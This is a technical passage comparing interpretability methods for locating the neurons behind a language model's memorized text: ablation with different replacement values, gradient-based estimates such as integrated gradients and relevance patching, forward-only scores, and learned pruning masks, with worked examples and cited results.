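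A high single score, like the copying neuron's, is therefore good evidence that the model relies on that neuron for the text in question, provided the score is well above the noise and repeatable. A low score is much weaker evidence that a neuron is unimportant, since redundancy, compensation and counterweights all lower scores. Adding up single scores is a reasonable way to predict the effect of removing a group when the measure is the margin and the total disturbance is small. It is risky when the aim is to erase a behaviour completely, because that takes the model far from the state in which the scores were measured.

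Checking a particular group takes one more forward pass. The researcher removes the whole group and compares the effect with the sum of the neurons' individual scores. A large difference shows that the neurons interact, though not which ones.

### Why testing every group is no remedy

The direct way to find interactions would be to remove neurons in every combination. At the speed Chang and colleagues measured on Pythia-6.9B, testing every pair on one text would take 250 years, and testing every group of three would take about 45 million years. The sets that researchers remove in DEL contain hundreds of neurons or more.

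Even complete data on pairs would not be enough to predict the effect of removing many units. For the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the single effects and pair interactions together predict a rise in loss of 0.27. Including every group of three raises the prediction to 0.76, but the actual rise is 11.4. Almost the entire effect appears only when all four units are removed.

Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the best group of neurons by ablation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers can still test every subset of a short list, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the work. A list of 30 has about a billion subsets, and testing them all would take two years at the same speed. If the list is chosen using single-neuron scores, it will also leave out neurons A and B from the example above, which each score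 zero.

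## Is zero the right value to put in a neuron's place?

Zero-out ablation represents a missing neuron by setting its activation to zero, a value some neurons rarely take. A neuron that is active on nearly all text adds a roughly constant vector to the residual stream, and later layers adapt to that vector during training. Setting the neuron to zero removes this constant part as well as any information about the particular text. It can also push later layers into states that never occurred in training, which may raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role (the off-distribution objection).

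In the three-neuron example, the first neuron's activation is 2. Suppose it averages 1.5 over ordinary text, so that only 0.5 is particular to this text. Replacing the activation with this average lowers the margin from 2 to 1.5 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.201. The neuron's score is then +0.074, compared with +0.566 when the replacement is zero. If the third neuron averages zero, its score stays at +0.186, so it now ranks above the first.

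That example has no later layers, so it doesn't show how a replacement value can disrupt them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm: "deletion", the loss of information the model needed, and "spoofing", the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model process the text as if it were a different one, or produce incoherent activations in later layers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and relies on a single component to identify the right one. Deleting the component's information should leave each answer at 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the opposite case could put the wrong answer at 100%, for an infinite loss.

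Li and Janson also argue that the harm from unfamiliar activations depends on how later layers respond to them, not on the unfamiliarity itself. A neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never produced.

### Other values to put in

The main alternatives measure different things:

| Replacement | What the score measures | What it needs |
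|---|---|---|
| Zero | the effect of losing the neuron's whole output | only the model and the text |
| Mean | the effect of losing what differs from the neuron's average | reference texts |
| Value from another input | the effect of swapping in another text's information | at least one other text |
| Optimal constant | the least average harm any fixed value can do | reference texts and an optimization for each neuron |

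The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Li and Subramani average each neuron's activation at each token position over altered versions of the task's own prompts. Those averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as a shared template. For a memorized poem, averaging over general text makes more sense, because the aim is to remove what sets the poem apart from ordinary English.

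A neuron's average can be an unusual value for it. If a neuron is at zero on 95% of tokens and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes, so zero is more normal for it. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose using the most common value instead, which they call "peak ablation". They tested only units in attention blocks and deliberately left out feed-forward neurons, whose activation function favours positive values, so their results are weak evidence about the neurons discussed here.

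A researcher can take the replacement value from a random text or from one that matches the original except for the relevant detail, such as a name. Matching works best when the two texts line up token by token. Li and Janson point out that adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position. A memorized software licence has no obvious matched version, so a researcher would probably have to use unrelated text.

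### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average, over reference texts x, of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the neuron held at a, and L measures the difference between them, here using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The neuron's score is the average difference that remains at a*.

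Their main theoretical result is that this score is never higher than the score from using zero, the mean or the value from a randomly chosen text, if all are measured on the same reference texts. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can score lower than the best constant. Randomly drawn values can't either, because their score is an average over many constants. The best constant also carries no information about the text, so Li and Janson attribute any extra harm from the other methods to spoofing.

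To compare the values in the three-neuron example, suppose there are two reference texts, the original and one other. The first neuron's activation is 2 on the original text and 1 on the other. The second and third neurons behave the same on both texts, and their contributions cancel.

| Value put in | Average divergence over both texts | Score on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.219 | +0.566 |
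| the other text's value | 0.075 | +0.186 |
| mean, 1.5 | 0.019 | +0.074 |
| optimal constant, 1.42 | 0.018 | +0.089 |

The mean is almost as good as the optimal constant here. It does slightly less harm on the original text, which can happen because the optimal constant minimizes only the average harm across inputs. Li and Janson show that the mean is exactly optimal if the output depends linearly on the activation and L is the squared difference. In a strongly nonlinear model, the mean can be a poor choice.

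The reference set must contain more than the memorized text. If there is only one prediction to match, the best constant is the neuron's existing activation, so every neuron scores zero.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, replacing each of its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of these components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts, in which they changed only the names.

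| Replacement | Average divergence | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| value from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| value from a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal score was 11% of the zero score and 33% of the mean score. So on this task, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from choosing zero as the replacement value. But these components are much larger than neurons. A neuron can move the residual stream only along its own output vector, so the choice of value may matter less for most neurons.

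Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that the tuned constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But other researchers found backup heads on this task, which makes that argument less convincing.

### How much the choice changes the results

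Replacing the activations of a set of neurons with zero or with their means often leads to similar conclusions. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy lost when they ablated a task's neurons instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the intact accuracy. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own neurons, minus the average loss when they ablated another task's neurons. The table gives averages for the neurons chosen by each of their two methods.

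| Measure | Neurons chosen by | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Necessity | relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Specificity, in points | integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Specificity, in points | relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Necessity differed most in the two Llama-3.2-3B models with neurons chosen by relevance patching. It fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in the base model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the instruction-tuned one. On addition problems, specificity was noticeably higher under mean ablation in three of the five models.

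This is good evidence that the main conclusions about these sets don't depend on using zero, but weaker evidence about individual scores. Necessity subtracts the damage from removing random neurons, so any general disruption from zeroing partly cancels out. A set can also keep the same total effect even if its members change places in the ranking.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also found that zero and the mean do similar amounts of damage. They took the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for one task and measured how much accuracy Qwen2.5-32B lost on other tasks of the same kind when they replaced those neurons' activations. The losses are in percentage points:

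| Kind of task | Zero | Mean | Value from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.5 | 6.2 | 19.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 6.2 | 8.0 | 32.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 3.7 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| Social reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

Activations from the matched prompts do much more damage because those prompts have a different correct answer, and the activations push the model towards it. The choice of neurons probably adds to the difference, since Han and colleagues selected them by estimating the effect of this same replacement. A large effect from a matched prompt therefore doesn't mean deleting the neurons would do as much harm.

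How closely zero ablation and mean ablation agree depends partly on the model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared the two methods on entries of the residual stream. The methods' results had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in models whose average activations are near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT2-XL, where the averages are often further from zero. The two methods are identical when a unit's mean is exactly zero, so the same reasoning applies to feed-forward neurons, although the study measured a different kind of unit.

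The true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of replacement value matters for single neurons. They compare each replacement value with a neuron's activations on a true statement and on a matching false one. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, respectively. Replacing both with the midpoint, 2, removes the difference. Zero is below even the activation on the false statement, so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" on both statements. The neuron would then appear helpful on the true statement and harmful on the false one.

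Mean ablation can fail in a similar way on individual prompts. If the overall mean is 2 but a particular pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, replacing 2.6 with 2 also goes well past the "false" value of 2.4. Ahmad and colleagues find that these errors are largest for pairs with similar activations. The errors tend to cancel over many balanced pairs, but not in a sweep for one memorized text. This cancellation may help explain why results for sets of neurons look stable.

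### When zero is the right choice

Zero is the natural value when the neuron will actually be removed. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) prune attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and note that zeroing one has the same effect as deleting it. The same is true of a neuron, so zero-out scores suit a developer who plans to delete neurons to make a model smaller or remove a memorized text. Any disruption to later layers is then part of the effect the developer wants to measure.

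Even in pruning, a developer could use a better value than zero. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that mean ablation is equivalent to replacing a component with a constant vector. For neurons, the developer could multiply each deleted neuron's average activation by its output vector and add the results into one vector per layer, which takes almost no memory. This requires using the same average for a neuron at every token position.

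Zero is also reasonable for neurons that are usually inactive or that were trained with dropout. Li and Janson explain that dropout trains later layers to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many units, which makes behaviours harder to locate.

Zeroing a neuron is a poor way to show that it carries information about a particular text. A neuron whose activation has a large constant part can score highly on almost any text, as the "always on" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B might. Zeroing can also miss an informative neuron. If a neuron is usually active but silent on one text, its silence may be informative, but zeroing it changes nothing. Mean ablation can reveal both errors.

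### What the alternatives cost

An exhaustive sweep still needs one forward pass per neuron, whatever value the researcher puts in.

Mean ablation takes little more compute than zero ablation. One forward pass on a reference text records every neuron's activation, so averaging over 1,000 texts of similar length adds about 0.2% to the compute for a sweep of Pythia-6.9B, and the researcher can reuse the averages for other memorized texts. Using activations from another input also adds little compute with one donor text. But a single donor may be unrepresentative, and averaging results over ten donors requires ten sweeps, which would take about 85 hours at the speed Chang and colleagues measured.

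Optimal ablation adds far more work because each neuron needs its own search for the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If each neuron needed 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass on a text of similar length, finding the constants for Pythia-6.9B would take about 300 times as much computation as the sweep, or about 106 days on the same GPU. The researcher could reuse the constants for other texts, but only when removing neurons one at a time, because the best constant for a neuron can change when others are removed with it.

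## What do gradient-based scores gain and lose?

Gradient-based methods can score every neuron in a model with one forward and one backward pass, instead of a separate run per neuron. The backward pass computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each activation, and a researcher can use that slope to estimate the effect of setting the activation to zero. The estimates work well for neurons with small effects but can badly underestimate some of the neurons with the largest effects. Integrated gradients and relevance patching are meant to reduce that error, but both measure something slightly different from the effect of removing one neuron.

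### The first-order estimate

Let L be the memorization loss and h a neuron's activation. The gradient ∂L/∂h is the slope of the loss at the current activation. Zeroing the neuron changes the activation by −h. If the slope stayed the same all the way to zero, the loss would change by the slope times that distance:

zero-out score ≈ −h × ∂L/∂h

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it leaves out curvature. When the researcher zeroes the neuron at every token position, the estimate is the sum of this product over the positions.

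In the three-neuron example, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is minus the probability of the wrong token, or −0.119 at the intact margin of 2. Each neuron's estimate is therefore 0.119 times its contribution to the margin. The table also shows an estimate that includes the curvature at the starting point.

| Neuron | Contribution | Slope only | Slope and curvature | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
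| first | +2 | +0.238 | +0.448 | +0.566 |
| second | −1 | −0.119 | −0.067 | −0.078 |
| third | +1 | +0.119 | +0.172 | +0.186 |

The slope alone ranks the neurons correctly, but it gives the first neuron less than half its true score. The loss curve bends upwards, so its tangent at the intact model lies below it everywhere else. The estimate therefore understates the harm of removing a helpful neuron and overstates the benefit of removing a harmful one. Many researchers ignore the signs and rank by size, which here would tie the second and third neurons, although the third's true effect is more than twice as large.

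Including the curvature removes most of the error. Hassibi and Stork used second derivatives to prune networks in 1992. But a single backward pass doesn't provide them, and computing them exactly for every neuron would take much of the compute that a sweep does.

The slope-only estimate also comes partly from work on pruning, where developers look for the units they can delete with the least harm. Kramár and colleagues credit it to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), who used it to prune image-recognition networks.

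At the speed Chang and colleagues measured on Pythia-6.9B, the forward and backward passes needed for gradient-based scores should together take about a second, compared with 8.5 hours for the ablation sweep. The backward pass already computes a gradient at each token position, so scoring positions separately requires no extra passes.

Gradients may also be more precise than ablation for the weakest neurons. An ablation sweep subtracts two nearly equal losses, so rounding errors can hide a small effect, as they did in Mishra's 16-bit experiment. A gradient score avoids this subtraction, so its rounding error mostly shrinks along with the score. The linear approximation behind the score is also most accurate for small changes. Some of the disagreement Mishra found between gradient estimates and true ablations may therefore come from noise in the ablations.

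### Confident predictions

Memorized text is an awkward case for the first-order estimate because the model is so sure of most tokens. For a choice between two tokens, the slope of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong one, so it almost vanishes when the model is confident. Suppose one neuron supplies the entire margin of 6 on one suffix token, and another supplies the entire margin of 1 on a different token:

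| Margin the neuron supplies | Intact probability of right token | True rise in loss on that token | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.380 | 0.269 |

Removing either neuron makes the model's prediction of the token that neuron supports no better than a guess. The true scores rank the neuron with the margin of 6 higher, but the first-order estimate scores the other neuron 18 times as high. Averaged over a suffix, first-order scores give the most weight to the memorized tokens that the model predicts least confidently. An ablation sweep has a milder form of this bias. It also gives low scores to neurons whose removal only slightly weakens a confident prediction, but it does detect when removing a neuron makes the prediction fail.

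A researcher can avoid this by taking the gradient of the margin instead of the loss, which would make the estimate exact in the three-neuron example. Kramár and colleagues note that a difference between two logits suits the estimate better because it is linear in the model's final outputs. However, the researcher must choose a wrong token to compare with, and the choice may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

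### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. Dai and colleagues used it to find their knowledge neurons, and Chang and colleagues adapted it to memorized text. Let h be the list of all activations in one layer at the position where the model predicts a given suffix token, and let P be the probability of that token. The score of neuron i is:

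score = hᵢ × (average of ∂P/∂hᵢ as the layer's activations go from 0 to h)

The path scales every activation in the layer by the same factor α, which runs from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues then average the scores over the suffix tokens. They use the probability instead of the loss, so a helpful neuron still gets a positive score.

Using the rise in loss makes the method easier to compare with ablation. In the three-neuron example, scaling the whole layer from zero gives the neurons scores of +0.566, −0.283 and +0.283. These add up to 0.566, the rise in loss from removing all three neurons. The first neuron's score equals its zero-out score only because the other two scores cancel. The second neuron scores −0.283, although removing it alone changes the loss by −0.078.

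Integrated gradients therefore divides the effect of zeroing out a whole layer among its neurons, rather than estimating the effect of removing each neuron while the others stay. If the path scaled only one neuron, the average gradient times the neuron's activation would exactly equal its zero-out score. But for each neuron, that would take several gradient computations, while ablation takes one forward pass.

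Averaging gradients along a path helps when the output has saturated. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this for an image classifier. As the picture fades in from a blank baseline, the output for the correct class rises quickly and then flattens. The gradient is close to zero at the full picture, even though the picture determines the answer. The gradients earlier on the path show which pixels produced the rise.

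The same property can reveal some redundant neurons that an exhaustive sweep misses. Zero-out ablation and the first-order estimate both give neurons A and B from the earlier example a score of zero, because a later layer caps their combined signal. Integrated gradients increases both signals together from zero, so their sum doesn't reach the cap until halfway along the path. Each neuron therefore gets a score of 1.5 on the loss, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 3.

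This only works if A and B are in the same layer, because Chang and colleagues scale one layer at a time. The six "an" neurons are all in different layers, so they could still mask each other's effects. Redundancy within layers may help explain why integrated gradients beat zero-out ablation in DEL on Pythia-2.8B, but the method did worse than ablation on GPT2-XL.

The post *Interpretability* also defends integrated gradients from first principles, arguing that it is the only method that meets five conditions for a fair division of credit. One condition is linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs must equal the weighted sum of their separate scores. Another is that the method must behave consistently when the same activations are described in different coordinates, so that all the credit goes to the direction of the activation vector.

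This last condition is less compelling for neurons than for activations in general, because the nonlinear function singles out individual neurons. The conditions also concern how to divide a total, so a developer who wants to know the effect of deleting one neuron needs a different quantity.

### Why integrated gradients took 43 minutes

Chang and colleagues closely follow the open-source code *knowledge neurons*, which approximates the average with 20 points along the path. The code's evaluation script, *pararel_evaluate.py*, has the same default. For GPT models, the code repeats the calculation for every token of the expected answer and averages the results. By Chang and colleagues' formula, each layer also needs its own path. For a 48-token suffix on Pythia-6.9B, that makes:

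20 steps × 32 layers × 48 tokens = 30,720 gradient computations

Integrated gradients took 43 minutes in total, or about 84 milliseconds per run, compared with 58 milliseconds for an ablation. It was still about 12 times faster overall, because zero-out ablation needs 17 times as many runs.

The number of computations integrated gradients needs depends on the number of layers and suffix tokens, so adding neurons to each layer makes each computation slower but doesn't add more of them. If a developer enlarges width and depth in proportion, the total compute grows as P^(4/3), where P is now the parameter count, compared with P^(5/3) for the sweep. This is why the sweep was faster on Sakarvadia and colleagues' very small models. A long suffix would also favour the sweep, because integrated gradients needs more computations for every extra token. A suffix of several hundred tokens could erase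 its speed advantage on Pythia-6.9B.

Much of this computation is avoidable. Chang and colleagues tried between 20 and 300 steps and found no benefit from using more, but they don't report trying fewer than 20. Taking one gradient of the average loss over the suffix, instead of one per token, would need only 640 computations and a minute or two, but it would change the scores. Their version changes a layer only at the position that predicts the current token, so it misses neurons that act earlier in the text and influence the suffix through attention. Scaling the layer at every position would include those neurons.

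Dai and colleagues' original method included a filtering step that can't be applied to memorized text. The code finds the high-scoring neurons for each of several phrasings of one fact, such as "The capital of france is" and "France's capital is a hotspot for romantic vacations", and keeps only neurons that recur in a set share of the phrasings. This removes neurons that matter only for one sentence's wording. For a verbatim poem or licence, the exact wording is the behaviour being localized, so Chang and colleagues had to rely on the scores alone.

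### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the first-order estimate to activation patching, where the replacement is the activation h′ from another input instead of zero:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) × ∂L/∂h

This takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. Setting h′ to zero gives the estimate for zero-out ablation, which needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. Nanda calculated a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for scoring GPT2-XL's 1,200 attention heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. The same arithmetic for its 307,200 neurons gives a reduction of about 7.7 million-fold.

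Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. This is encouraging for neurons, which are smaller than heads. Nanda also argued that false negatives are the most serious errors. If a score wrongly ranks a neuron high, actually patching it reveals the mistake, but nobody checks the neurons at the bottom of the list.

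Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompts, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the replacement activations came from a matching prompt about Beijing and China. Ranking components by attribution patching found the most important ones with less computation than any other approach they tried. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text.

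These results may overstate how accurately gradients estimate zero-out scores, because Kramár and colleagues always used replacement values from real text and did not test zero. If a neuron is active on nearly all text, its value on another prompt may be close to the original, while zero is far away. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate, and its error grows with the distance from the original value.

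### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching produces false negatives, one of which is saturation. Suppose a single neuron sends a signal of 2 to a later layer that caps it at 1, and the margin is 6 times the capped signal minus 3. A small change to the signal doesn't affect the margin, so the gradient is zero, and so is the neuron's gradient-based score. But removing the neuron lowers the margin from 3 to −3 and raises the loss by 3, so zero-out ablation gives it a high score, unlike neurons A and B.

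In their tests, saturation was worst in attention, where a head may already give almost all its weight to one token. For the vectors that determine these weights, they corrected the estimate by recomputing the weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all heads this way takes less computation than two forward passes, but the method doesn't apply to neurons. For neurons, they reduced the problem by taking the gradient at the activation h, after the nonlinear function. A flat region in the neuron's own function then doesn't distort the estimate, though later layers can still saturate.

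The other cause is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the vector it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read that vector. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

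Ordinary compensation is usually too weak to cause such a large error. The estimate would miss the neuron only if the direct and indirect effects almost cancelled. In the middle layers of McGrath and colleagues' model, later layers offset about 70% of a removed layer's effect. With a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.70, the same 10% mistake would change the estimate from 0.30 to 0.23.

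Kramár and colleagues' repair, which they call GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For each layer, they run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, and compute a new estimate for every neuron. They then combine the estimates from all the layers:

GradDrop score = (sum of the sizes of the estimates) / (number of layers − 1)

The divisor is one less than the number of layers because blocking a neuron's own layer always gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the neuron above is in a 32-layer model and its indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. The score is 1.30/31, or about 0.042. This is below the true effect of 0.10 but about four times the plain estimate, which may be enough to move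 the neuron up the ranking.

On the city prompts with Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Kramár and colleagues tested their explanation on three of these neurons by dividing the direct effect by the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The two high ratios fit the explanation well, but the neuron with no direct effect must have been missed for another reason, such as indirect routes that cancel each other.

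GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that computation if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-6.9B, the 32 extra backward passes take about as much computation as 64 forward passes, still far less than the 524,288 forward passes in a full ablation sweep. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged scores over many prompts, because near-perfect cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts. With a single memorized text, there are no other prompts to average over, so GradDrop is more useful.

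### Relevance patching

Relevance patching deals with saturation by changing the backward pass itself. Arora and colleagues run the model forward as usual, but compute the gradients as if several nonlinear steps were linear:

- Normalization steps divide a vector by its overall size. The method treats that size as a constant.
- The activation function in Llama models is x × σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. The method treats σ(x) as a constant.
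- The method treats attention weights as constants.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, as in gated blocks, the method halves the gradient to each.

A neuron's score is its activation times this modified gradient. With a zero baseline, the score needs no second prompt, which makes it suitable for a memorized text.

The rule for the activation function shows why this helps. At x = −1.28, the function's output is −0.28 but its slope is almost exactly zero, so an ordinary gradient would make x look unimportant. With σ(x) held at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by x gives −0.28, which is the whole output and also the amount that setting x to zero would remove.

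Relevance patching halves the gradient where two signals are multiplied, which prevents double counting. If signals of 3 and 4 multiply to make 12, an activation times its gradient gives 12 for each, or 24 in total. Halving the gradient gives 6 each, which adds up to 12. Integrated gradients also gives 6 each if both signals grow from zero together. Both methods therefore divide the credit between the signals, whereas zero-out ablation measures the full drop from removing either one, which is 12.

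A gradient-based score that holds attention weights constant may miss part of a neuron's effect. The neuron may help to recite a text by changing which earlier tokens a later head attends to. Zero-out ablation includes this effect.

Arora and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. If the ranking is good, keeping the top neurons and replacing the rest with their averages should preserve the margin between the right and wrong verb forms, while replacing only the top neurons should destroy it. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. Relevance patching outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. It still needed fewer neurons when both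 methods used zero as the baseline.

These tests measure the effects of groups of neurons, but Arora and colleagues also tested one high-scoring neuron on its own. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found that one neuron in layer 23 stood out in a group that seemed to promote capital cities. Changing only this neuron's activation, between zero and twice its normal value, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is good evidence that a high score can identify an individually influential neuron, but it doesn't show that the method finds all of them.

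Li and Subramani scored attention heads and feed-forward blocks with both relevance patching and a version of integrated gradients, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the heads and blocks that either method selected for a task, both selected 23%. By the same measure, the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. These results are a reason for caution, because changing the method altered which heads and blocks were selected more than changing the task did.

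The two methods' choices of single neurons overlapped even less, yet removing either set did about the same damage. Both methods evidently find neurons that matter, and each probably misses many that the other finds. Chang and colleagues' benchmarks don't show which is better for memorized text, because they include integrated gradients but neither relevance patching nor the plain first-order estimate.

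### Scores from activations alone

The cheapest rivals need no backward pass at all. The simplest is Chang and colleagues' Activations:

score = average over suffix tokens of |h| × (length of v)

This score doesn't account for what later layers do with the neuron's contribution, and it doesn't show whether that contribution helps or harms. If the output vectors in the three-neuron example have lengths of 1, 1 and 2, the scores are 2, 1 and 1, so the harmful second neuron gets the same score as the helpful third.

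A more selective forward-only score counts only the part of a neuron's contribution that points towards the right answer. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the neuron's activation at the last prompt token by the amount its output vector directly adds to the target token's logit. The score shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that logit and ignores output in irrelevant directions, but it leaves out all indirect effects. On Kramár and colleagues' city prompts, the median neuron had no direct effect, because a neuron at an earlier position can affect the final prediction only through attention.

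Pan and colleagues used the score to choose which neurons to change when editing facts. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, their edits succeeded 99.8% of the time. The edits scored 84.2 on one measure of how well other facts are preserved, compared with 37.4 for the widely used editing method ROME. These results show that the method is useful for editing, but they are weak evidence that the score finds the right neurons. The method trains new values for the selected neurons' output vectors, and that training can succeed even if the score selected the wrong neurons.

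A common argument for forward-only scores is that they take less computation. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* says that integrated gradients and patching are hard to use on millions of neurons because they require so much computation. The objection is fair for integrated gradients when it takes 30,720 gradient computations per text, but weak for activation times gradient, which takes only about three times as much computation as a forward-only score.

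### A comparison of eight scores

That extra computation appears to be worthwhile. Shilov and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eight scores for finding groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. With each score, they selected the top five neurons per layer at the last token of about a million prompts and looked for groups that repeatedly appeared together. They then zeroed neurons to test whether each group was necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction in at least one layer. The table gives the share of 852,263 prompts for which some group passed this test, using at most 10,000 groups per score. The baseline takes the groups found with the best score and shuffles their neurons within each layer.

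| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
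| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

The gradient carries most of the information, since no score based on activations alone beat the shuffled groups. Multiplying the gradient by the activation adds a good deal more, as expected from the first-order formula, because zeroing a neuron whose activation is already near zero changes little even if its gradient is large. The choice of output to differentiate matters much less.

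The percentages are not accuracy rates for single neurons. A score could rank neurons well on each prompt and still do badly here if the important neurons don't recur in groups. The comparison also didn't include exact zero-out scores, so it doesn't show how much the estimate loses relative to them.

Shilov and colleagues also checked activation times gradient against 28 neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had linked to addition. On addition problems, the 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 neurons included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, which use a similar mechanism, the top 40 included 14 of 15 known neurons. Choosing 40 at random would find almost none. But the reference neurons come from another search method, so the overlap shows that two quite different methods agree, but not which neurons both missed.

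The poor results for activations alone contrast with DEL, where Activations made Pythia-2.8B forget almost as much of the target text as zero-out ablation did. The two tests use different criteria. In DEL, a neuron counts if removing it along with many others damages one text, and large activations are a reasonable guide to that. Shilov and colleagues needed small groups of neurons that explained particular predictions, so neurons that are highly active on most text would be of little use. Activations also did heavier damage to other memorized texts in DEL, which fits this explanation.

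## What do pruning-based masks gain and lose?

A learned mask gives every neuron a trainable multiplier. Training adjusts all the multipliers together so that the model still predicts the memorized text with as few neurons as possible. This takes hundreds or thousands of training steps instead of one run per neuron, and it can reveal redundant neurons that single removals miss. But the result depends on settings that need tuning, and the neurons a mask keeps may be only one of several sets that work.

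### Slimming

In both of Chang and colleagues' mask methods, the researcher freezes the model's weights and multiplies each neuron's activation h by a mask value m. A value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and 0 switches it off. Slimming trains the mask values to minimize:

memorization loss + λ × (|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |m_N|)

The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the mask values, and λ sets its weight. Every mask value starts at 1, and training keeps it between 0 and 1. A neuron's final mask value is its attribution score.

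In the three-neuron example, the neurons contribute 2, −1 and 1 to the margin. The best mask depends on the penalty:

| λ | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Margin with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful second neuron always gets a score of zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. A weak penalty keeps both helpful neurons, a stronger one keeps only the first, and a penalty of 1 switches off every neuron.

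With λ at 0.1, the third neuron runs at a fifth of its normal strength. But a researcher who removes neurons can only leave it on or switch it off, so the model tested during training differs from any model the researcher will use. Chang and colleagues report that Slimming gives most neurons values between 0 and 1, and they added Hard Concrete to fix this.

### Hard Concrete

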